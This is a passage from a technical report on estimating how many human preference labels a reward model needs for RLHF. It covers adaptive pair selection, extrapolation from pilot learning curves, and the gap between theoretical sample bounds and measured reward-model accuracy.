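The √log M law applies to pairs that the planner fixes before any labels arrive. Adaptive collection, which uses early labels to choose later pairs, can take far fewer comparisons. If the pairs are fixed in advance, annotators must compare all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 responses to be certain of finding the best one. In a knock-out tournament, they need only 999 comparisons, provided every label is correct.

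Collecting comparisons in rounds also helps limit overoptimisation, because new pairs can include responses that the current policy has learned to write. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, dividing a move of length d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final true reward by βd log k. They derived this result but did not test it, and it assumes α and β are the same in every round.

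Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined frequent updates with a rule for choosing informative pairs. Their policy, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, generated 16 responses to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs. The reward model had 100 additional small networks, called heads, that each predicted the probability that an annotator would prefer one response to the other. The algorithm sent the pair with the highest variance across these predictions to be labeled.

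The variance is 0.16 if half of the heads predict 90% and the other half 10%, but zero if they all predict 50%. In the second case, the label is still unpredictable, but every head predicts a near-tie. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the rule favored comparing "positive" with "Neutral" and ranked "Positive" against "Positive sentiment" last. The algorithm updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices.

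With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate of ordinary offline training with 200,000. In offline training, all the responses came from the original policy. At $1.30 per label, the labels cost under $26,000 instead of $260,000. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of the saving, because frequent updates without it also did much better than offline training. Those updates worked well only after Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant to each training signal, which stopped the policy's performance from collapsing partway through training.

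A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the choices instead of human annotators, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The same simulator judged the final win rates. Human annotators whose tastes consistently differ could make it harder to tell which pairs are informative.

### From a tenfold to a thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million adaptively chosen labels would match 1 billion offline labels. They fitted each method's win rate with

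w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the policy draws level with the baseline, and b determines how quickly its losses shrink after that. Doubling n multiplies the share of lost contests by 2^(−b).

The paper's text doesn't give a and b, but the two matches it reports imply a ratio between the exponents. As the adaptive labels increase 50-fold, from 20,000 to 1 million, the matching number of offline labels increases 5,000-fold. So b must be about 2.2 times as large for the adaptive method as for the offline one (log 5,000/log 50). If the true ratio were 1.8, 1 million adaptive labels would match only about 230 million offline ones.

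The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each. The projection therefore extends to at least 5 times as much data as the experiment had for the adaptive method, and 5,000 times as much for offline training. The formula must also fail eventually, because it predicts that the win rate will approach 100%. If the baseline already gives the best possible answer to 10% of prompts, no policy can win more than half the contests on those prompts, so the overall win rate can't exceed 95%.

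The formula also conflicts with the √log M law. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a policy whose responses are better by a wide margin g loses about e^(−g) of its contests. For that fraction to fall as n^(−b), g has to grow in proportion to log n, which is faster than √log n. The fits of Aouad and colleagues are too close to show which kind of growth is right, and a forecast for a billion labels depends heavily on which one is used.

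### When choosing pairs doesn't help

Other experiments have found much smaller benefits from adaptive selection, or none. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared it with random selection for models of up to 7 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Both methods used fresh responses from the current policy, so the experiment isolated the choice of pairs. Adaptive selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some training runs of one small model from collapsing. They tested only one selection rule, which favored prompts with varied responses and then pairs with wide predicted margins.

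The choice of rule can matter a lot. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) generated responses with 30 language models and tested several ways of pairing the responses, with another language model as the judge. The table shows the percentage-point improvement over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the policy and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

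| How the pair is chosen | Policy (DPO) | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain prediction | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A large model's response against a small model's, with no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair, a rule similar to the one in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, produced a worse policy than choosing pairs at random. One possible reason is that DPO teaches the policy to imitate the preferred response, even if both responses are poor. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* instead used the labels to train a reward model, which then scored new responses.

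The policy did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs that had large predicted gaps than with 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection, so the policy needed at most a quarter as many.

The method in the last row of the table needed no labels, because Melikidze and colleagues treated the larger model's response as the better one. It gave the best policy under DPO but by far the worst reward model, and its advantage disappeared with two other methods of training the policy.

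A poorly designed adaptive rule can even waste almost every label. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies an algorithm that favors responses whose advantage over a reference response is uncertain. In the paper's example, the reference is better than two alternatives. The advantages of both alternatives are uncertain, so the algorithm keeps comparing the two with each other and learns nothing about how either compares with the reference. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays well short of the best one for e^(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the range of rewards and β is now the strength of the KL penalty. That is about 11,000 rounds for r/β = 10 and about 240 million for r/β = 20. Li and Yan avoid the problem by comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

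### Forecasting when the pairs aren't known

Adaptive collection uses a future reward model to choose most of the pairs, so a forecast made before collection cannot be based on their feature coverage or average margin.

The number of labels also depends on the answers. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, consider a fixed pool of pairs with known features, where the target is to predict the preferred response in every pair. Their approach concentrates labels on pairs whose margin could still be positive or negative. An estimated margin of 3 ± 2 needs no more labels, while one of 0.2 ± 0.5 does, although its interval is narrower. In their analysis, the requirement grows with the largest value of

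(uncertainty about the margin)² / (true margin)²

over all pairs in the pool. As with votes on a single pair, halving the margin can quadruple the requirement. In experiments on real and synthetic preferences, Zhao and Jun needed fewer labels than existing methods, but the planner would have to know the true margins to calculate the saving beforehand.

A stopping rule is more practical than committing to a total. The planner can collect labels in batches, test the policy after each one, and stop when the policy reaches the target or the gains no longer justify the cost. The tests need human judgements of the policy's new responses, because a rising score from the reward model may only reflect overoptimisation.

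This is hard to fit into an ordinary labelling contract. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, while the typical contract that Lambert describes has six weekly deliveries. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version that retrained only after every 25,600 choices. It beat offline training over the full run, but with an order of 20,000 labels it would be the same as offline training, because the order would end before the first update. A planner who wants the tenfold saving therefore has to arrange much faster deliveries, and should budget for as many labels as offline training needs if the annotators can't provide them that quickly.

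## Can a pilot batch forecast the rest of the learning curve?

A planner who can't arrange quick deliveries can still label a small pilot batch, measure how accuracy grows within it, and extrapolate. A pilot uses the project's own prompts, annotators and base model, so it avoids the biggest problem with curves from other projects. But reaching the target usually takes several more doublings of the data, and curves that nearly coincide within the pilot can be far apart by then.

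### From pilot to forecast

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Label the pilot and keep some of the pairs for testing, with no prompt appearing in both parts.
2. Train reward models on nested subsets, such as the first 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 comparisons. Use several random seeds at each size and average the accuracies.
3. Fit a curve to the averages.
4. Invert the curve to find the number of comparisons at which it reaches the target.
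5. Attach an interval by repeating the calculation with resampled versions of the pilot and with other kinds of curve.

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) applied this procedure to computer vision. They collected the forecast amount of data and retrained the model, and if it still fell short, they fitted the curve again and collected more.

Training settings affect the forecast's accuracy. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, extrapolated the accuracy of image classifiers from a few examples per class. A power law was off by an average of 9.2 percentage points when they tuned the learning rate at each dataset size, 13.8 points when they kept it fixed, and 6.2 points when they trained just the last layer. A reward model with frozen features may therefore also be easier to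 forecast than one whose whole network is trained.

Several seeds are necessary because single runs vary widely. In *ResponseRank*, reward models trained on a tenth of the data had RewardBench 2 scores with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the average of five such runs would still have a standard error of about 2 points. Extra seeds also can't measure how much results would differ with another pilot batch. A pilot of 8,000 comparisons can be split into eight separate subsets of 1,000, but it provides only one set of 8,000, the size that matters most for the extrapolation.

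### What each curve assumes about the ceiling

Most forecasts use one of three formulas for the accuracy A(n) after n comparisons.

- **Logarithmic:** A(n) = a + b log n. Every doubling adds the same number of points. There is no ceiling, so the curve eventually passes 100%.
- **Power law with a floor:** A(n) = c − bn^(−k). The error falls towards a floor, so accuracy rises towards a ceiling c. Every doubling closes the same fraction of the remaining gap.
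- **Exponential:** A(n) = c − be^(−n/s). Every additional batch of a fixed size closes the same fraction of the gap, so accuracy levels off much sooner.

Suppose a pilot gives accuracies of 64.0%, 66.0%, 67.6% and 68.9% at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 comparisons, and the target is 73%. The three doublings added 2.0, 1.6 and 1.3 points. If every further doubling adds 1.3 points, reaching the target takes 3.15 more doublings, or about 71,000 comparisons in total. But each gain so far has been about a fifth smaller than the one before. If every further gain also shrinks by a fifth, accuracy can never pass 74.1%, and reaching 73% takes about 1 million comparisons. At $1.30 per comparison, the data would cost $92,000 under the first forecast and $1.3 million under the second.

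Fitting each formula to all four points by least squares gives an even wider range.

| Curve | Ceiling | Largest miss within the pilot | Comparisons needed for 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | None | 0.19 points | 43,000 |
| Power law with no floor | 100% | 0.15 points | 57,000 |
| Power law with a floor | 74.3% | Under 0.01 points | 830,000 |
| Exponential | 69.1% | 0.15 points | Never reaches it |

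The logarithmic forecast is below 71,000 because the fitted line includes the larger early gains. The power law with a floor fits almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for it because it has three adjustable numbers and is fitted to only four points. Its forecast is also extremely sensitive to small changes in accuracy. If gains shrink by exactly a fifth and the last accuracy is 68.88% instead of 68.9%, the requirement rises from 1 million to 1.3 million.

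### How much the test set can distinguish

An accuracy of 69% measured on 2,000 test pairs has a standard error of √(0.69 × 0.31 / 2,000), or about 1 percentage point. All the curves in the table miss the measured accuracies by less than a fifth of that, so we can't use the pilot to choose among them.

Testing every model on the same pairs cancels some of the error. If two models order 15% of the pairs differently, the standard error of the gain between them is about 0.9 points, compared with 1.5 for separate test sets. The smaller error is still more than half the size of the gains in the example.

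An error of one percentage point in the last accuracy can change the forecast dramatically. If that accuracy had been 69.9%, the gains would show no steady slowdown, and a logarithmic fit would forecast 26,000 comparisons. If it had been 67.9%, the best-fitting power law would level off at about 69%, and the target would seem unreachable.

Collecting a little more data doesn't reliably show whether gains are constant or shrinking either. At 16,000 comparisons, the predicted accuracy is 70.2% with constant gains and 69.9% with shrinking gains. Even if both predictions were exact, separating them by two standard errors would take about 124,000 test pairs. At 64,000 comparisons the gap is 1.4 points, which is easier to detect, but by then the planner has bought nearly all the data needed under the cheaper forecast.

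Forecasting accuracy at a given number of comparisons is much safer than forecasting how many comparisons a target accuracy needs. At 71,000 comparisons, the predicted accuracy is 73.0% if gains are constant and 71.5% if they shrink. These forecasts differ by only 1.5 points, but the two curves' estimates of the comparisons needed to reach the same accuracy differ by a factor of 14.

### How accurate forecasts have been on other tasks

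Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, trained text classifiers on four datasets, including film reviews and news articles. They fitted curves to the accuracies reached with 1% to 10% of the data, then used the curves to forecast the accuracies with 55% to 100%. Forecasts from a combination of three formulas were off by about 0.9 points on average. They also used their curves to find where accuracy stops improving much, but the accuracy estimated at that point was 2.4 to 5.6 points away from the result with all the data.

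An error of even 0.9 points in forecast accuracy can greatly change the sample requirement. If gains shrink by a fifth per doubling, the forecast for the invented project is 1 million comparisons. The project would actually need about 156,000 if true accuracy were 0.9 points above the forecast curve, and about 200 million if it were 0.9 points below. Mahmood and colleagues found the same problem with real images, where small errors in forecast accuracy led to errors of 120,000 to 310,000 images in the estimated requirement. Their forecasts improved when they used a correction factor tuned on an earlier dataset and collected data in up to five rounds instead of one.

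Jain and colleagues used 16 image classification datasets to test forecasts of how much data a model needs to reach a target accuracy. They set the target at the accuracy reached with 90% of each dataset and extrapolated from only a few images per class. The power-law estimate was more than 1,000 times too high on three of the datasets and about a fifth of the true requirement on another.

Collecting data in rounds lets a planner add to an order that was too small, but it can't recover the money wasted on a first order that was 1,000 times too large. Jain and colleagues therefore limited each round to sizes where the forecast was still fairly certain. With this limit, a better curve and at most five rounds, the average error on every classification dataset was between ordering 20% too little and ordering 2.3 times the right amount.

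Forecasts were much less accurate when they extrapolated further. A power law's average error in predicting accuracy was 9.2 points when fitted to a few images per class, 3.2 points with 30% of the data, and 1.4 points with half. The effect of doubling a dataset is thus fairly predictable, but the targets in the example are between three and seven doublings away. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports close forecasts, for language models learning mathematics by reinforcement learning. It predicted the rest of training from the first 30% of steps, an extrapolation of less than two doublings.

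### When the interval is wrong too

In *Sample size determination via learning-type curves*, Dayimu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2023) forecast how well a model would predict five-year survival from breast cancer. They measured performance by the C-statistic, a kind of pairwise accuracy. Each pair has one patient who died and one who survived, and the C-statistic is the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. Guessing gives 0.5.

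An ordinary least-squares fit to data from only 50 patients forecast a C-statistic of 0.90 with 1,640 patients. Its 95% interval ran from 0.56 to 1.23, although no C-statistic can exceed 1. A Gaussian process, which treats the learning curve as a power law plus smooth random deviations, used the same data to forecast 0.74, with an interval from 0.69 to 0.79. The actual value was 0.76.

The Gaussian process was clearly better here, but its intervals can be too narrow. On another breast cancer dataset, it estimated a ceiling of 0.80 from 300 patients, with a standard error of 0.009. With all 1,978 patients, the estimate was 0.76, more than four standard errors lower. The standard error was probably too small because Dayimu and colleagues drew many overlapping subsets from the same 300 patients, so repeated draws couldn't show how much another 300 would have differed. The same problem arises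 if a planner repeatedly resamples one pilot and treats the results as independent. The ordinary fit better reflected the uncertainty, with a ceiling of 0.81 and a standard error of 0.29.

Intervals can also be based on past forecasting errors. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) extrapolates from pilots of 30 people and bases its 80% intervals on its own errors in earlier studies. Such intervals account for errors that resampling misses, such as choosing the wrong formula, provided the earlier studies are similar to the new one.

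### Learning curves that bend the wrong way

All the formulas above assume that more data helps and that each extra comparison helps less than the one before. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested these assumptions on learning curves for many standard methods and 72 tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves significantly violated at least one assumption. In 7% of cases accuracy fell and hadn't recovered by the largest training set size, and in 4% it fell temporarily. Fitted power laws typically had more than ten times the squared error on curves that violated either assumption.

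The rate of ill-behaved learning curves depended heavily on the method. Logistic regression, which has the same form as a Bradley-Terry model with frozen features, had ill-behaved curves on 5.3% of datasets, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate that the statistical test allows. Small neural networks had them on 27.9%, though standardising the inputs fixed most of the problems. Neither figure necessarily applies to a pretrained language model, but the neural network result suggests some caution about training a whole network.

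A temporary fall often happens when the number of training examples is close to the number of features. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) explains this for a linear classifier trained by least squares. As examples are added up to that point, the classifier has to estimate more directions at once, including some with very little variation, where small errors have large effects. For a reward model with 4,096 frozen features, the fall would come at about the third point of the example pilot. Logistic regression is much less prone to such a fall, so it is worth checking for but shouldn't be expected.

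Performance can fall permanently as data are added only if the model cannot represent the best answer and training minimises something other than the evaluation measure. Reward models often meet both conditions, since the Bradley-Terry formula is only approximately true and training minimises the logarithmic loss, while the planner measures accuracy. Meeting them doesn't make a fall likely, but a fall can be severe. Loog and Viering cite a constructed problem where linear classifiers trained with any of a common class of losses, including the logarithmic loss, end up wrong almost every time as the data grow.

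### Forecasts for reward models

No published study seems to have fitted a reward model's learning curve to a pilot batch and then checked the forecast against comparisons collected later. Aouad and colleagues come closest, but they fitted their formulas to all dataset sizes at once, so even a good fit doesn't show that results from the smaller datasets could have predicted the rest.

The averages published in *ResponseRank* allow a small test. The table shows the result of fitting a logarithmic curve to the RewardBench 2 scores with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the data and extrapolating to the full dataset.

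| Training | Score with 40% of the data | Forecast with all of it | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes through the data | 43.4% | 49.8% | 52.6% |
| Two passes | 38.8% | 44.4% | 51.1% |

Both forecasts are too low, even though each point is an average of 30 runs and the extrapolation covers only a 2.5-fold increase in data. With two passes, the planner would have forecast that reaching a score of 48.8% takes nearly twice the full dataset, when 80% of it was enough. The gains per doubling were growing, so a curve with a ceiling would have done no better. RewardBench 2 comes from a different source than the training pairs, and accuracy on pairs from the training source may be easier to forecast. But for a planner who cares about performance on other data, an extrapolated learning curve can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

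### Borrowing the shape of earlier curves

A small pilot shows current accuracy much better than it shows how quickly the gains will shrink, so the planner can take the rate of shrinkage from earlier datasets and use the pilot only to estimate the other parameters. In the example, assuming that gains shrink by 10% per doubling gives a forecast of 87,000 comparisons. Assuming 15% gives 183,000, and 20% gives 1.2 million when fitted to all four points. If earlier curves reliably put the figure between 10% and 15%, the forecast would be precise enough to budget with. Published reward model curves are far less precise than that, since even their average gain per doubling varies fivefold.

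Jain and colleagues noticed that the logarithm of the error often follows a bend when data are scarce and a straight line later, so a power law fitted to the bend forecasts poorly. They trained a simple model on learning curves from other datasets to predict where the bend ends, then fitted everything else to the new data. This reduced the average error in predicted accuracy from 9.2 to 5.8 points. The predicted end of the bend was often wrong by a large factor, but this did little harm to the forecasts. The method also helped with image models, even though none of the earlier curves came from them.

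In the study of clinical endpoints, ordinary curve fitting had an average forecast error of 0.260, measured in units of rank correlation, across 64 tasks. This was hardly better than the error of 0.274 from assuming that the full study would do no better than the pilot. Expectations learned from earlier cohorts cut the error to 0.180, so most of the improvement came from the earlier data. Using one set of expectations for all types of task gave an error of 0.205, so borrowing from similar tasks also helped.

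But borrowing can also make a forecast's interval too narrow. When Dayimu and colleagues added a larger breast cancer dataset to their Gaussian process, the 95% interval for the C-statistic narrowed to 0.72–0.73, which excluded the actual value of 0.76. For overall survival, the same method improved the forecast from 0.61 to 0.70, close to the actual 0.69. With least squares, borrowing made both forecasts worse, at 0.98 and 1.00. For a reward model, a planner could test the method beforehand by treating the first few thousand comparisons in each of several old datasets as a pilot and checking how often the intervals contain the later accuracies.

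### What else a pilot can measure

Even if a pilot can't determine how much data the reward model needs, it can provide measurements instead of guesses for the cost of a usable label, how long annotators take, and how often they agree. It also allows rough estimates of margins and connectivity, like those Pukdee and colleagues made for public datasets.

These measurements apply to the main order only if the pilot is a random sample of the same pairs. Liu and colleagues gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where the annotator couldn't determine a preference. They report agreement of 81% for purely human labels on objective pairs and 76% on subjective ones. A pilot drawn from the prioritized pairs would make the remaining pairs look easier to label than they are. The budget should also account for discarded pairs. If annotators reject 10% of pairs, 71,000 usable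 comparisons require about 79,000 attempts.

A pilot can help the planner choose between ways of collecting pairs, but the best choice at 8,000 comparisons may not be the best for the full order. In the best-of-N experiments by Pukdee and colleagues, for example, a large N would have had an advantage in a pilot, but that advantage would have largely disappeared by the end of a big order. Yan and colleagues found a similar problem when they used small training sets to choose between learning methods. Their procedure almost always picked one of the two best methods when the learning curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when they crossed frequently.

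*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated ratings of the same responses to forecast how much human scores rise when responses scored higher by a reward model or an AI judge become slightly more common. The method needs no policy training because it only reweights existing responses. For summaries scored by a Skywork reward model, including the curvature of the gain as well as its initial slope reduced the forecast error by 27%. A planner can use this forecast to estimate how useful the current reward model is under light optimisation. It doesn't show how much better a reward model trained on ten times as many comparisons would be, or what happens once the policy writes responses unlike those in the pilot.

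## Do the theoretical measures predict the measured curves?

Statistical theory's forecasts are most definite for reward models with known features. The four-dataset experiment described earlier comes close to that case because Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 4,096 frozen features. With 10,000 comparisons each, these models ordered 74% to 82% of test pairs correctly.

The bound of Zhu and colleagues gives a very different number. Suppose margins are at most 3, the target is a squared margin error of 0.1, and the planner accepts a 5% chance of failure. The curvature constant γ is then 0.045. With the unknown constant C set to 1, the bound requires

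n = (4,096 + log 20) / (0.1 × 0.045²) ≈ 20 million comparisons.

At $1.30 each, these would cost $26 million, while 10,000 would cost $13,000.

*A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of the bound for linear rewards in which every constant is explicit. It gives 21 million for the same target, so the unknown constant isn't the cause.

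### Where the factor of 2,000 comes from

Most of the gap disappears if we replace worst-case assumptions with typical ones. Suppose the true margins are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5, so that about 95% of them are between −3 and 3. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.177. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Calculation | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Bound with C = 1 | 20 million |
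| Large-sample formula, every margin equal to 3 | 907,000 |
| Large-sample formula, typical margins | 232,000 |
| The same, for 82% accuracy instead of a squared error of 0.1 | 26,000 |
| Actual number used to reach 82% (UltraFeedback) | 10,000 |

The largest reduction, a factor of 22, comes from dividing by γ instead of γ², as in the earlier comparison of the two formulas. Zhu and colleagues argue that their bound is optimal in how the error scales on the hardest problems, but the constant for an ordinary dataset can be far smaller.

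Changing the target saves another factor of 9. If a learned margin equals the true margin plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance e, then

accuracy = 1 − arctan(√e / 1.5) / π.

A squared error of 0.1 corresponds to 93% accuracy, which none of the four reward models reached. A squared error of 0.91 is enough for 82% accuracy. The bound limits the error in the size of the margins, to which all 4,096 directions contribute, but many of those errors never change the order of two responses.

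With 10,000 comparisons, the large-sample formula predicts about 75% accuracy, but the UltraFeedback model reached 82%. The other three datasets match the theory's assumptions less well because they came from different sources than the test pairs. The UltraFeedback result is surprising because the formula should overestimate accuracy here. It assumes far more comparisons than features, and there were only 2.4 comparisons per feature. With fewer than about two per feature, some set of weights usually fits even coin-flip labels perfectly. Predictable labels are easier to fit, and once the fit is perfect, the learned weights can grow until training stops. This may be why the learned margins averaged around 10.

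The most likely explanation for the good result is that pre-training had already shaped the features. In the formula, all directions in feature space count equally. But a pre-trained language model probably represents the difference between a helpful answer and a muddled one along directions in which the features vary a lot, and a reward model can learn those first. If the standard deviation of the margins is 1.5, the formula implies that 82% accuracy with 10,000 comparisons corresponds to about 1,600 effective features instead of 4,096. If the standard deviation is 1, the number is only about 830. Either way, a planner could calculate the effective number only after seeing the accuracy.

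A much cruder rule comes closer than the bound. *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, a thesis from the 1990s, cites a rule of thumb that training data should contain about ten examples for each quantity the model must estimate. With 4,096 features, that gives about 41,000 comparisons. The thesis describes the rule as having no firm theoretical basis and concludes that the field "lacks a predictive theory of data requirements".

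### When a power law looks like a logarithm

Theory and measurement also seem to disagree about the shape of the curve. With known features, the squared margin error falls in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law, whereas researchers often fit accuracy with a logarithm. Over a limited range, both can describe the same curve. Let n₀ be the number of comparisons at which the squared error equals the variance of the true margins, which is about 10,000 for 4,096 equally important features. The accuracy formula then becomes

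accuracy = 1 − arctan(√(n₀/n)) / π.

The table shows this curve and the share of single labels the same reward model would match if annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model.

| Comparisons | Accuracy on the true order | Match with single labels |
|---|---|---|
| n₀/4 | 64.8% | 59.6% |
| n₀/2 | 69.6% | 62.6% |
| n₀ | 75.0% | 65.6% |
| 2n₀ | 80.4% | 68.4% |
| 4n₀ | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| 8n₀ | 89.2% | 71.8% |
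| 16n₀ | 92.2% | 72.5% |

Between n₀/4 and 4n₀, each doubling of the data adds 4.8 to 5.4 points of true accuracy, so the curve over this 16-fold range is almost perfectly logarithmic. Agreement with single labels flattens sooner because it can't exceed 73.4%. Even so, a logarithm fitted from n₀ to 8n₀ misses it by less than 0.4 points, which is too small a difference to detect with a test set of 2,000 pairs.

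The exponent matters farther from the middle of the curve. In the formula c − bn^(−k) from the previous section, if k = 0.1, the gain from each doubling of the data is 7% smaller than the last, which is easy to miss. If k = 0.5, it is 29% smaller, and the bend should be visible after three or four doublings if the measurements are precise.

The theory predicts the slopes of the curves less well than their shape. In the middle of the curve, it predicts a gain of about 3 points per doubling of the data, measured against single labels, but the helpfulness, summary and MultiPref curves described earlier rose by only about 1 point. Reward models close to the noise ceiling would improve that slowly, but their gains should also shrink with each doubling. However, a logarithm, which has constant gains per doubling, fitted the helpfulness curve well.

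A simulation by Pukdee and colleagues shows similarly slow improvement under nearly ideal conditions. The labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward model had the same architecture as the network that generated the true scores. As the number of comparisons rose 256-fold, from 512 to 131,072, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.245 to 0.098, a factor of 2.5. Large-sample theory predicts a factor of 16. In the paper's bound, the squared error falls as 1/√n, which would give a factor of 4.

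Part of the reason is that the error was small to begin with. All the true scores lay between −1 and 1, so even a model that had learned almost nothing couldn't be far off. The theory overestimates both the error when data are scarce and how fast it falls as data are added. A planner who measures the error in a pilot and extrapolates at the theoretical rate would therefore underestimate how much data they need. In this simulation the squared error fell roughly as n^(−1/3), and at that rate halving the typical error takes 64 times the data, compared with 4 times at the theoretical rate.

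### Bounds that use the data

Chen and colleagues point out that, for rewards that aren't linear in known features, the earlier bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that never shrinks, so even unlimited comparisons wouldn't guarantee a small error. Chen's bound removes this term. It also replaces the unknown true weights with the learned ones, which is meant to make the bound computable.

Computing the bound requires limits on the size of the reward's first and second derivatives with respect to the weights, and on how quickly the second derivatives change. It also requires α, the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix like Σ, but with the gradient of each margin in place of the feature difference z. A planner can calculate α before labelling if the features are frozen, because the gradient is then z. If the whole network is trainable, the gradients depend on the learned weights,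 so α can't be calculated until the labels have been collected. The bound also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true reward exactly, which nobody can check beforehand.

A more basic problem is that the bound gives no number when a network has more trainable weights than there are comparisons. A covariance matrix calculated from n comparisons has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so α is zero in that case. A reward model with a billion trainable weights would need at least a billion comparisons before the bound applied.

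Chen and colleagues trained a reward function with just 84 weights for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. After training on 100 samples, the reward function ordered 73.4% of pairs correctly. Adding 50 random samples raised this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to increase α raised it to 96.4%. Choosing pairs this way worked well, but the bound is too loose to be useful for forecasting. With 150 samples and 95% confidence, the smallest typical margin error it could guarantee is about 110, even if every other constant takes its most favorable value. The error of a reward model that orders 96% of pairs correctly is clearly much smaller.

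*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total regret, measured as lost win probability, over T rounds of adaptive collection. The part of the worst-case bound that depends on coverage grows as d√T. If the feature differences have an average squared size of at least v in every direction, this part becomes √(dT/v), so the bound shrinks as coverage improves.

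Under the paper's assumptions, however, this bound can never beat the worst-case rate. Feature differences have length at most 1, so their average squared components along d perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, and v can't exceed 1/d. Substituting v = 1/d gives √(dT × d) = d√T, which is the worst-case rate, and a smaller v makes the bound worse. A planner also couldn't know v in advance, because the condition has to hold for every policy that training might produce.

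The working version of the method drops the theoretical uncertainty and rescales its estimate in each round to keep the typical exploration bonus constant. This may be sensible for choosing which responses to explore, but the bonus no longer shrinks as data accumulate, so a planner can't use it to decide when to stop collecting data.

The paper also measures how the collected comparisons spread over 512 features derived from a language model. For the new method, it reports an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum, with 59% of the variation in the ten strongest directions. These figures can't both be right, because if ten directions hold 59% of the variation, the effective dimension as the paper defines it is at most 10/0.59², or about 29, which is under 6% of 512. If the 59% is correct, a few directions account for most of the variation, which would support the idea that pre-training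 makes the real problem much smaller than the number of features suggests.

### Errors that more comparisons can't remove

All these bounds describe how fast the error falls, while *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* describes where it stops falling. The paper compares a reward model's loss with the lowest loss possible for someone who knew the true choice probability for every pair, and splits the difference exactly into two parts. The embedding loss, described earlier, arises when the features don't distinguish responses that people tell apart. The agreement cost arises when no set of scores fits people's combined preferences.

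Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In a Bradley-Terry model, each preference alone implies a margin of log 2, or about 0.69. But the three margins around a loop must add up to zero, and these add up to 2.08. The best-fitting model therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, however many labels it is trained on.

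Pukdee and colleagues simulated a milder version of this problem by altering the choice probabilities so that no set of scores could reproduce them. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the Bradley-Terry model was correct. The learned scores were no less accurate, so this error might not matter to a planner who needs only the scores.

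Knowing the floor beforehand would be very useful, because forecasts from a pilot depend heavily on where the curve levels off. But the decomposition requires the pooled choice probabilities for pairs that share responses, and even a finished preference dataset rarely has enough votes to estimate these.

The paper also reports experiments with jokes, types of sushi and chatbot dialogues, in which the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size. It concludes that richer representations can make a reward model worse. This couldn't happen with unlimited data and perfect training, because the model could ignore the additional features, so the increase in loss must come from limited data or imperfect fitting. If limited data is the cause, the best embedding size depends on the number of comparisons, which doesn't appear in the decomposition.

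### Ranking datasets is easier than forecasting a number

Other researchers have tried to measure directly how hard a dataset is. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define usable information as

H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that a given type of model can reach when it predicts labels without seeing the inputs, and H(Y|X) is the lowest loss when it sees them. Encrypting a text leaves all its information in place, but a language model can no longer use it, so the usable information falls.

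Researchers can use this measure to compare datasets for the same model. Ethayarajh and colleagues found, for example, that one dataset of logical inferences between sentences had more usable information for the language model BERT than another dataset for the same task. For preference data, if the two responses appear in random order, H(Y) is exactly 1 bit, so usable information is 1 minus the reward model's loss in bits. A held-out loss of 0.60 in the units used earlier is 0.87 bits, which leaves 0.13 bits of usable information. Ranking preference datasets by usable information therefore gives the same order as ranking them by held-out loss, and it requires labels and a trained reward model.

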